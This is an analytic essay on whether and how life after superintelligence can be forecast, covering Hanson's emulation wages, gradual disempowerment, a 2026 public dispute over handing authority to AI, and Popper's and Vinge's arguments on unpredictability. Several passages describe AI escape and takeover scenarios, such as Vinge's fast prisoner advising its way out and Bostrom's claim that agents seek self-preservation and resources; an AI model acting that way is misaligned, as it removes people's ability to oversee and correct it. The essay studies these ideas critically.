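*Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's 2024 book, asks what people would do in a well-governed world where technology has reached its limits and machines do all work better than people. Bostrom does not predict that this world will come about. He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant in it. In shallow redundancy, they lose their jobs but can fill their time with useful leisure. In deep redundancy, the leisure becomes useless too. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill has the same effect, or to shop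 if a machine is better at picking things they will like, and machines might even do some of the work of raising children better than parents.

Bostrom thinks such lives could still contain pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, and purposes people give themselves or one another, as players do in a game. They could also contain traditions and relationships where it matters who takes part; for example, a robot can't keep your promise to visit your grandmother.

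In Bostrom's world, people would probably not stay bored, because they could redesign their brains. He distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which technicians could switch off, from whether a life is actually interesting. Psychologists could in principle forecast the feeling, but whether a life is interesting is partly a question of value, so it could not be settled by showing that people are contented.

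If machines do everything better, people no longer need to do a task just to get the result. They might still do it for other reasons, so anyone who predicts idleness has to assume that results were their main reason for doing it.

### Fukuyama, Habermas and Agar on what people could lose

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined human nature as the behaviour and traits that are typical of humans and come from genes rather than environment. He thought equal rights depend on a quality all humans share, whatever their class, skin colour or talent. In a 2004 article for *Foreign Policy*, he warned that transhumanism might harm equality first. Enhanced people might claim more rights than unenhanced people, and rich countries would get the technology before poor ones. He also thought human traits are so closely connected that people who removed jealousy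 might also lose love.

Fukuyama fears this outcome and wants governments to prevent it. His theory alone doesn't support the forecast, because equal rights have never required equal abilities. A physicist and a person who cannot read each have one vote. Enhanced people would also have to decide that their greater abilities entitled them to more rights. That is a reasonable worry, because groups that believed themselves superior have often taken rights away from others on much weaker grounds.

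In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) discussed children whose parents choose their genes. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing and reject it, but they cannot do the same with a gift for mathematics that their parents selected, because the choice is permanent and was made without them. Habermas thought such people might be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, or as the equals of those who designed them. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because the child would presumably have agreed.

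Habermas supported this psychological prediction with a theory of morality rather than with studies of people. Nobody chooses their own genes, and some children might mind their parents' choice less than bad luck. Researchers could find out by asking them. The argument also hardly applies to adults who enhance themselves, as Kurzweil expects them to, because they would choose the change themselves.

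The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which raises important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that some experiences are valuable to members of one species but not another. He expected radically enhanced people to lose touch with many of the experiences and relationships that give human lives their value. They might not mind these losses, but Agar thinks we should judge the change by what we care about now.

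Agar and Bostrom could agree completely about what would happen to someone who became posthuman and still disagree about its value. Bostrom gives weight to how the new life would look to someone able to appreciate it, and Agar to how it looks to us now, so observing posthumans would not settle the question. Agar also offers a wager against uploading. If there is a real chance that the upload would not be conscious, and medicine can already give you a long and healthy life, you would gain little by uploading and could lose everything. The wager is advice, so it predicts what people will do only if they are prudent.

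### Faruque's Islamic critique and Buchanan's reply

Faruque argues against Kurzweil's theory that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could store as well as a brain could. According to the Islamic philosophers Faruque follows, consciousness is a kind of presence, a self-awareness that comes before any thought or mental picture, so no copy of someone's mental pictures would contain it. If they are right, a forecaster can still predict that people will try to upload themselves, but must add that their consciousness will not be transferred.

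He also uses the Qur'anic idea of *fiṭrah*, an innate, God-given disposition that accords with the oneness of God. It can take different forms in different times and cultures without changing fundamentally. Technology could therefore lead people away from it but not replace it. *Fiṭrah* is both an essence and a moral standard, and a survey of future people's traits could neither confirm nor refute it.

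Faruque's social predictions are easier to test. He expects Kurzweil's programme, which treats enhancement as a personal choice, to weaken communities. He also thinks that if only the wealthy can afford enhancement, they will gain a lasting advantage in intelligence and income. Neither prediction requires Islamic metaphysics, and an economist could make the second from prices alone.

*Human Nature and Enhancement*, by the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2009), replied to critics who appeal to human nature as a guide. Buchanan pointed out that human nature includes bad traits as well as good ones, since people are typically capable of cruelty and inclined to favour their own group. He argued that we need some other standard to decide which traits to keep, and that once we have it, knowing that a trait is part of human nature adds little. He also doubted that human traits are as tightly connected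 as Fukuyama supposed. Evolution tends to build organisms in partly separate modules, so engineers could sometimes change one without ruining the rest.

Buchanan's first point is hard to answer, but it concerns which traits people should keep and doesn't weaken the predictions. Jealousy could be a bad trait and still be impossible to remove without harming love. On inequality, he predicted in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that governments would have a reason to spread useful enhancements widely, as they spread literacy and vaccination, because they gain when their citizens become more productive. Those precedents are encouraging, though literacy took centuries to reach most of the world. Governments would also gain much less from productive citizens if machines did nearly all the work.

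### Selection without anyone's consent

Kurzweil and his critics argue about what people would want. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could remove what people value even if almost nobody wanted that. Suppose one group reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while everyone else spends a little on music and friendship and grows by 9%. If the first group starts with 1% of the world's wealth, it will own half in about 500 years. If the rates are 100% and 90% a month, which uploads or AI systems might approach, reaching half takes about seven and a half years.

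Bostrom explored two bad outcomes. In one, uploads buy specialized software for one mental task after another, until efficient collections of modules have replaced unified minds and nobody is conscious. In the other, minds survive but stop having fun. He suggested that humour, dance and art may have spread because they were hard-to-fake signs of health and intelligence. Beings that could inspect one another's abilities directly would not need such signs, and those that gave up these activities could spend the time working.

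This theory holds only if the drawbacks of enjoyment outweigh the motivation and new ideas it provides, and if copies keep the habits of their originals. People with a shrinking share of the world's wealth also wouldn't necessarily die out. If their wealth stayed the same while others grew a thousand times richer, they could go on playing the violin, unless the others bid up the price of land and energy or took their property.

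Bostrom feared these outcomes but gave no probability for them. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination by a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making body at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a machine. The singleton would change what competition rewards, for example by taxing growth that came at the expense of everything people value.

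### Hanson's inference from cheap copying to low wages

Hanson (2016) made the most detailed forecast of this kind in *The Age of Em*. He assumed that brain emulation becomes cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and applied standard economics. Most of the emulations, which he calls ems, would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive humans. They would work for most of their waking hours, in an economy that doubled every month or so. Ordinary humans would retire, and those who had investments would live on them.

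He concludes that em wages would fall almost to the cost of staying alive. The inference has four steps:

1. Running an em costs a certain amount per hour for hardware, power, cooling and space.
2. If an em can earn more than that, somebody can profit by running another copy.
3. Each new copy competes with the others for work, which lowers the wage.
4. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage has fallen to the running cost.

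A common textbook model gives a rough estimate of how many copies this would take. If workers receive two-thirds of all income and the total amount of equipment stays the same, the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers. The table starts with a wage of 100 times the running cost.

| Rounds of copying | Workers for each original worker | Wage (running cost = 1) |
|---|---|---|
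| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 1 |

A human population would need centuries to double twenty times, while the number of copies of a file might double that many times in an afternoon. Building the hardware to run the copies would take longer. If chip factories couldn't keep up, the copies would bid up the rent on machines, so most of an em's wage would still go to the owner of the chips.

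Wages would still fall, as Hanson predicts, if the model allowed equipment to grow. They would hold up if companies built factories as fast as they copied workers, but when a computer that runs an em earns many times its cost, investors will buy computers before factories. They will continue until a dollar earns the same in either, and by then the wage will have fallen to the computer's running cost, including a normal return for its owner.

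Hanson also does not have to assume that most people would want to be copied. The shift to smaller families kept population growth from offsetting the gains in income only because most people took part. But if 99% of ems (brain emulations) refused to make copies of themselves, copies of the remaining 1% could still fill every job, provided that employers found them suitable.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Hanson about which people employers would copy. He expected them to prefer humble, uncomplaining workaholics with almost no personal life, whereas Hanson's ems still have recognizably human friendships and loves. Both assume that employers would choose whom to copy, but they differ on which traits make a good worker. The wage argument doesn't resolve this, so it supports predictions about pay much better than predictions about character.

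Hanson also has to assume that no authority prevents copying. A worldwide limit on copies, or a minimum wage for ems, would keep pay above the cost of running an em. He expects places that allow copying to outgrow places that ban it, which is likely if each government acts alone.

His starting condition now looks doubtful because, as of 2026, machine learning is far ahead of brain emulation. If an AI system can do an em's job for less than it costs to run the em, the em can't earn a living, and Hanson's crowded cities of ems will never exist. His reasoning about wages also applies to AI systems, because companies can copy them too. Pay for any task that AI can do as well as a person would tend towards the cost of running the AI, which could be less than a human worker needs to buy food. People could still earn more where customers insist on a human.

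### People who need one another less

Most people depend on others for work, company, protection and advice. If machines provided all of these, people might treat one another differently even if nobody became poor. The speech *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* develops this idea through what the speaker describes as a speculative story. In it, the greatest effects of AI come from tools that serve people's interests "too well", and there are no hostile machines.

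The prediction that affection will fade as people need each other less draws on the theory that need holds societies together, and it assumes that need produces most affection. That theory has some truth to it, since people are often more polite to a neighbour whose help they may want. But parents in rich countries love children who will never work on the family farm, and friends stay in touch long after they have stopped being useful to each other.

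Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, suggested in an interview that "perhaps it becomes a luxury to interact with another human being" (Berruezo, 2026, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*). People pay for luxuries because they want them, so in Ball's scenario people would still want human company, but it would cost more.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to institutions. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to pass them on. This gives people influence over institutions even where they have no vote. If AI replaced them in these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want, even without a coup or a hostile machine. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies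 could also use their new wealth to shape laws and culture, which would make the drift harder to reverse.

Oil states support the argument, but they differ widely. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions built while a government needs its people can outlast that need. It is much less certain that they would last if machines also did the policing and administration, because Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to run it.

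OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Ball's own views and not the company's, describes how the loss of influence might begin in business. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any competitor that keeps people involved. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems, and every other company faces the same pressure. Ball doesn't want this to happen. He holds that people have a right to remain in charge because they built civilization, a position he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* objects that he has no account of virtue or value to explain why human rule is worth keeping.

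### The dispute of November 2026

Ball's essay is based on a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October. In the lecture, he said many people in the AI industry quietly accept that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

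Others think it would be good to let AI decide humanity's direction. The blogger Scott Alexander considered what to do with a godlike AI if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals matched what was good for them. He wrote, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026) quotes him in *Handing over humanity*, an essay against the idea, and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned and how most of humanity would give its consent. She also met an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected AI to rule people permanently, although he told her this was not his "preferred outcome".

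The dispute became public on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of the idea compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also recalled a February interview in which Amodei favoured letting AI take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

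Rival executives had already spoken against such a handover, without naming Anthropic. Altman said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future". He called it "a terrible sales pitch" if curing cancer meant losing all control over that future, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Elon Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", though he has also backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

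Amodei answered the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He argued that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing a cancer drug. He thought it would save many lives, but he favoured limits on AI that builds its own successors and thought people would want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI did them better.

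Amodei then accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writings and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's post consistent with his earlier public statements.

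Most of these remarks are about what people should do, but the speakers' predictions are closer than one would expect from their quarrel. Wang, for example, seems to expect an outcome he opposes. In the same week that he rejected a handover, he said it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to Nash in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*.

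Accident statistics can show whether self-driving cars drive better than people because nearly everyone agrees that the aim is to arrive safely. Governing differs from driving because it includes choosing the aims. A superintelligence might predict the effects of a tax better than any minister, but statistics could not show who ought to pay it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear in principle but could be hard to apply. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. For example, a government could let AI draft its budget, then assess its citizens' benefit claims, then advise its judges. Officials might approve each step as a mere task and end up signing documents they no longer understood.

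Companies' actions are better evidence for a forecast than their leaders' statements. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Mowshowitz argues that no laboratory has a workable plan for building superintelligence while keeping people in charge. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, who hopes that monitoring and well-behaved AI systems could keep dangerous ones in check. The proposal would also need a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" remarked that organizations drift towards giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals, which is how someone inside a laboratory might experience Bostrom's selection argument.

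### Where human choice enters

The table sets each prediction beside the forecaster's attitude to it and the choice it takes for granted.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Attitude | What people must also choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines. | Welcomes it | To put the technology into their brains |
| Pearce | Suffering ends within a thousand years. | Welcomes it | To give up all pain, including grief |
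| Fukuyama | Enhancement destroys equal rights. | Fears it | To treat greater ability as a claim to more rights |
| Habermas | Designed people feel less like authors of their lives. | Fears it | To design their children |
| Faruque | Enhancement weakens communities. | Fears it | To pursue it as individuals |
| Bostrom (2004) | Competition removes fun or consciousness. | Fears it | Not to coordinate against it |
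| Hanson | Wages of copied workers fall to running costs. | Reports it | Not to restrict copying |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence over institutions. | Fear it | To let AI take over their roles |

Hanson's prediction about wages comes closest to following from theory alone. If copies are cheap and employers accept them, the prediction requires only a few willing workers and no effective ban. Kurzweil's prediction requires most people to cooperate, and his theory of what they want is far less secure than the economics of supply and demand.

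A forecast about what people want can fail because millions of people separately decide otherwise, as they did when they had smaller families. Forecasts based on competition usually survive such individual decisions and fail only if people act together. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November would be a joint decision of this kind, as would a law against AI that builds its own successors.

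Such decisions also depend on what people believe about the future. The sociologist James Hughes, whom Faruque cites, warned that people who await a great transformation can become passive because they think nothing they do will affect it. If Ball is right that many people in the industry believe the loss of human control is inevitable, fewer of them will try to prevent it, and their forecast will be more likely to come true.

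## Arguments that the change cannot be predicted

Kurzweil, Fukuyama and Hanson disagree about what will happen to people, but they all assume that at least part of it is predictable. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the parts of history that new knowledge shapes. A superintelligence would produce new knowledge faster than people ever have, so his argument should apply to its effects more than to almost anything else.

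### Popper's five steps

Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history must develop towards a fixed end, according to laws that scholars can discover. His main example was Marxism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the outline he gave in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. In substance, it runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
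2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicists have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, an engineer who had worked out in 1957 how the internet would operate would have made the discovery in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof but said he had one, which he published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to predict the result it will reach tomorrow, a machine would have to finish tomorrow's calculation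 today, so the result would no longer be a future one.

If the proof works, a superintelligence couldn't predict its own discoveries either. But the proof doesn't rule out predicting someone else's. A geometry teacher knows which theorem the pupils will discover in the next lesson, and a superintelligence might foresee human discoveries in the same way, as long as it didn't reveal them. People trying to foresee the superintelligence's discoveries would, like the pupils, lack the knowledge to do so.

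Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference. Even the critic would expect discoveries that nobody foresees, because people have always made them. Popper could not comfortably have given that reason himself, since he rejected induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from past cases.

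Popper's inference from the unpredictability of knowledge to the unpredictability of history is weaker. As Mises Wire points out, people who cannot foresee every important development may still foresee one of them, such as the end of capitalism. Popper partly agreed, writing that his argument excludes predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the events in question. New science will have almost no effect on how many people are old enough to vote next year, but it would greatly affect what people are like after superintelligence.

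In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), a review of the book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse replied that history also shapes the growth of knowledge. He argued that a discovery changes history only if it suits a society's needs and abilities, and that a forecaster can observe those needs as trends. For example, Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven ball in the first century, but nobody in the ancient world built a railway. Marcuse's reply helps somewhat in forecasting which inventions people would adopt, because some needs, such as relief from pain, change much more slowly than science does. It helps less in forecasting what the inventions will be. People had wanted to cure infections for thousands of years, but nobody could have inferred penicillin from that desire.

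In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Richard McDonough holds that Popper's argument refutes Marx's kind of historicism but does not apply to the theory of Oswald Spengler, a German writer who thought that cultures grow, age and die like organisms. But anyone who used such a life cycle to predict what happens after superintelligence would have to show that earlier cultures had gone through a similar change.

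### MacIntyre and the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre lectured on unpredictability in human affairs in 1972 (Systems Community of Inquiry, *Alasdair MacIntyre*, 2021). His book *After Virtue* (1981) contains the best-known version of Popper's argument. In it, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the hub, spokes and rim, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he invented it by describing it.

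In *Tempering predictions of progress*, Ballor quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent". Ballor adds that past experience still gives us good reason to expect radical innovations, though we can't know what they will be. But many technological forecasts don't involve radically new concepts. Ballor's example is a speech in which Bill Gates predicted progress in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting. These technologies combined existing ideas, and all are now ordinary.

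The Stone Age forecaster could also have described what the invention would do without saying how it would work. Someone who predicts an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them can guess that people will trade over longer distances, even without having invented the wheel. H. G. Wells did something similar in a 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy cities. He correctly predicted the destruction, although he got the mechanism wrong and had his bombs go on exploding for days. The usual definitions of superintelligence also describe what it could do rather than how to build it, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out predicting that it will exist.

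Missing concepts are an especially big obstacle to predicting what people would care about after superintelligence. To predict that people would one day go to prison for the freedom of the press, a Stone Age forecaster would first have had to think of writing, printing and the state. If people devote their lives to something we have no concept of, nobody can now describe what they will value. A forecaster could at most say that they will have new causes, and perhaps that they will quarrel over them.

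MacIntyre found three other sources of unpredictability, which Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition* summarizes. People cannot predict decisions they have yet to make. They also deal with one another as players do in a game, hiding what they know. And trivial accidents can have large effects. He still thought much of life is predictable, because people keep to schedules, behave in statistically regular ways and live under the same laws of nature.

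A machine that understood people very well might detect much of what they hide. But MacIntyre thought that social life requires people to be partly opaque to each other, so they might respond to such a machine by changing their habits or revealing less. He expected the generalizations of social science to resemble proverbs, which usually hold but have exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

### Conditional forecasts and forecasts of limits

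Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, which makes it tempting to think that a better social science could predict revolutions. Popper's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains it, begins with the difference between a conditional prediction and an unconditional prophecy, which has no "if" in it. Science mostly produces conditional predictions. To get a prophecy, a scientist has to add that the conditions hold:

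conditional prediction + statement that its conditions hold = unconditional prophecy

Long-term prediction works only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is not such a system, unlike the solar system, which is separated from other stars by empty space and whose planets repeat their orbits.

Hanson's claim that cheap copying of brain emulations would push wages down to running costs is a conditional prediction, which Popper allowed. To turn it into a prophecy about a society of emulations, Hanson would also have to know that the conditions will hold decades from now, and new knowledge can change them. The rapid progress of machine learning may already have changed them.

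Conditional forecasts escape Popper's argument, but they still need evidence. Popper expected economists to test a theory by seeing what happened when its conditions were met, and economists have observed many labour markets. Nobody has observed people living with a superintelligence. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the historian Peter Turchin, who checks mathematical models of social change against data from the past, but the past contains no superintelligence either. Forecasters can only reason from regularities observed under other conditions and hope that these still apply.

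Popper also warned against confusing laws with trends. A law states what always happens under certain conditions, while a trend is a fact about a particular period and can reverse when its causes change. Von Foerster's population formula described a trend that had lasted nearly twenty centuries, and it failed once people wanted smaller families. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson replied in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. Hudelson seems right, but a law derived from the behaviour of ordinary people might not hold for people who had rebuilt their own brains.

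Popper's own philosophy of science supports one kind of long-range forecast. He held that every scientific theory forbids certain events, so every well-tested theory implies a limit on what anyone will ever do, however intelligent they are. For example, no signal travels faster than light. Light would need about 0.057 seconds to cover the 17,000 kilometres between London and Sydney. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, this would seem like nearly 16 hours. The merged minds that Vinge imagined could therefore not be both that fast and spread across the planet without long delays, as they would experience them, between their parts. This forecast requires present physics to be right about the speed of light, but it doesn't require knowing what superhuman minds would discover.

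Limits that apply to human nature are harder to find, though some follow from logic. A superintelligence might give everybody a large house, but it could not give everybody the largest house in the street, so some people who care about outranking their neighbours would still be disappointed. We cannot work out from logic or physics whether people would go on caring about rank.

### The event-horizon thesis

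Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply whether or not anyone builds a thinking machine. The event-horizon thesis, from one of Yudkowsky's three schools, adds a reason specific to superintelligence. The thesis is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do.

Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try out solutions in the real world, while people can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines that ran such experiments much faster still would create a world as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterwards.

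Yet the same paper describes the minds that would follow the singularity, including selves that could be copied and merged. Vinge also expected some minds of roughly human ability to remain as parts of larger ones, some of them so devoted to a single task that today they would be in a mental hospital. He also made a hopeful prediction about values, that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He had no grounds for these predictions if every model fails at the singularity.

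A fairer reading of his claim is that we must give up detailed models. He was speaking partly as a novelist, who has to know details such as what the characters talk about at breakfast. A forecaster may need only a more general prediction, such as whether people will still eat breakfast.

One of Vinge's own arguments shows how someone can predict what a smarter or faster mind will achieve without knowing how. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. In a year, the masters would get through only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about half a minute. Vinge says that over some years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free, though he doesn't know what the advice would be.

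People might learn a few useful facts about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts, as other animals do with people. A butterfly that flies away from anything large will escape most collectors, though it knows nothing about collecting. Its model of human beings is extremely crude, but correct about the danger they pose.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The case for the event-horizon thesis relies on a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue. The argument is that if no weaker player can foresee Deep Blue's moves, the future after superintelligence is "absolutely unpredictable", in Yudkowsky's wording. Yudkowsky himself rejected this conclusion. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he pointed out that an observer who can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a much weaker opponent can still predict that Kasparov will win.

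The Elo rating system for chess players makes this exact. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, the expected score E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 doesn't have to mean a 91% chance of winning, because 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred games would also give 91 points. The result becomes easier to predict as the stronger player improves, even though a weak observer gets no better at guessing the moves.

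The chess example refutes the inference from unpredictable moves to an unpredictable future. But it relies on two conditions that chess meets and the world may not. The first is that skill decides the result. In some games it hardly does, and any careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against a superintelligence. The second is a record of earlier games from which to calculate Elo ratings, and no superintelligence has such a record yet.

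The observer also has to know what the stronger player wants. Elo's formula assumes that both players are trying to win, so it predicts an easy win for a grandmaster even if she is trying to lose to her granddaughter without the child noticing. The better the grandmaster is at chess, the more reliably she will lose. Similarly, an observer who is mistaken about a superintelligence's goals would be more wrong the more capable it was.

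Even a correct forecast that a superintelligence will achieve its goal may tell us little about what will happen to people. If we know that a chess game will end in checkmate, we know that the loser's king will have no escape, but not how many pawns will remain. Similarly, we can predict something about people from a superintelligence's success if its goal is about them, but their fate is harder to predict if its goal is to prove theorems.

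Bostrom offers a partial answer to this difficulty. He argues that an intelligent agent with almost any goal has reasons to stay in operation, keep that goal and acquire resources, much as strong chess players try to control the centre whatever they plan to do next. Someone could therefore predict, without knowing a superintelligence's goal, that it will compete with people for energy and land unless it cares about them or someone restrains it. That prediction would be important, but it would not cover how the survivors would live or what they would value.

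### Whether greater intelligence would change values

People could learn a superintelligence's initial goals from its designers or by testing early versions, but this information would go out of date if becoming more intelligent changed those goals. The same applies to people who enhance themselves. The question of whether greater intelligence changes goals rests on a philosophical dispute that goes back to the eighteenth century, which Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* presents as a disagreement between followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant.

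Humeans hold that people should change a belief that doesn't fit the world. They think a desire can't be wrong in this way, and that a desire that doesn't fit the world gives people a reason to change the world instead. Learning facts can still alter what people want as a means to something else. One reader of the essay gives the example of someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because they believe it is gin, and who loses that desire on learning that it is petrol but keeps the basic desire for a pleasant drink. On this view, a superintelligence could want anything at all. Bostrom makes much the same claim in his "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

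The Oxford University Press essay describes Kantians as thinking that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings should converge as they learn more. The reader who mentioned the gin objected that, for Kant, morality is a formal principle that every agent has to presuppose, and it doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If he is right, superintelligences might agree to respect certain rules and still pursue completely different projects.

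Humeans can point out that an intelligent agent has a reason to protect its goals. If you want to prove theorems, you will avoid a change to your brain that you know would make you want to collect stamps instead, because you would expect to prove fewer theorems afterward. People do sometimes try to change their own desires, as when they give up smoking, but a Humean would say they do this to serve another desire that matters more to them, such as the desire to live.

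The Oxford University Press essay describes how values might still converge. Every agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. A superintelligence that studied the universe deeply enough might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and give up its earlier goals to serve that purpose. People might not matter to it. The essay adds that to be reliably friendly, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships, and that this understanding would make it a rational agent. So engineers who tried to build a friendly superintelligence might produce the kind of mind that later disregards people.

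Two steps in this argument are doubtful. Friendliness may not require firsthand understanding, since doctors reliably treat pains they have never felt. The essay also assumes the Kantian view when it describes how values would converge. A Humean would say that a machine could learn of a cosmic purpose and remain indifferent to it, just as a person can learn that evolution "designed" them to have children and decide not to. The essay does show, however, that convergence might not be good for people.

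If Hume was right, people who become more intelligent will pursue their present basic desires by better means, so a psychologist who knows those desires could start a forecast from them. On the Kantian view in the essay, they will come to want what is worth wanting, so a forecaster would need to know what that is, and philosophers have not agreed on it.

Hume's and Kant's views both concern how reasoning affects desires, but a change in someone's brain can alter desires without any reasoning. An implant that improved memory might also make its owner less forgiving, because they would remember old insults more vividly. Experience can have the same effect. People who learn an instrument often come to love music that used to bore them. Such effects have to be found by experiment, and a forecaster could not derive them from either view.

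### Paul on experiences that change people

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about people who face changes of this kind. Some experiences teach you what they are like, and you cannot find out any other way. If you have never eaten a durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, no description will tell you how it tastes. Other experiences change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her examples include having a first child and, for someone deaf from birth, getting an implant that allows them to hear. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they also say you can't understand what it is like until you become one.

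Her argument is about rational choice:

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, you compare how good each possible future would be for you.
2. How good a future would be depends partly on what it would be like to live it.
3. You cannot know what a transformative experience is like until you have had it.
4. So you cannot choose it, or refuse it, rationally in the ordinary way.

Even someone who could see their whole future life in advance would have to decide whether to judge it by the values they will have then or the values they have now, a question on which Bostrom and Agar disagree. Bostrom's imaginary 170-year-old, who enjoys music far better than Mozart, illustrates both problems, because we can't hear the music and we don't know whether we would still want what that person wants.

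Some philosophers reply that people can rely on others who have had the experience. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2009 with women who were about to go on a speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group made errors about half as large when predicting their own enjoyment, so a stranger's testimony can be a better guide than imagination. But the date did not change the women's tastes. New vampires may praise their lives because becoming a vampire made them enjoy blood. The first people to merge with machines also could not rely on testimony, because no one would have had the experience before them.

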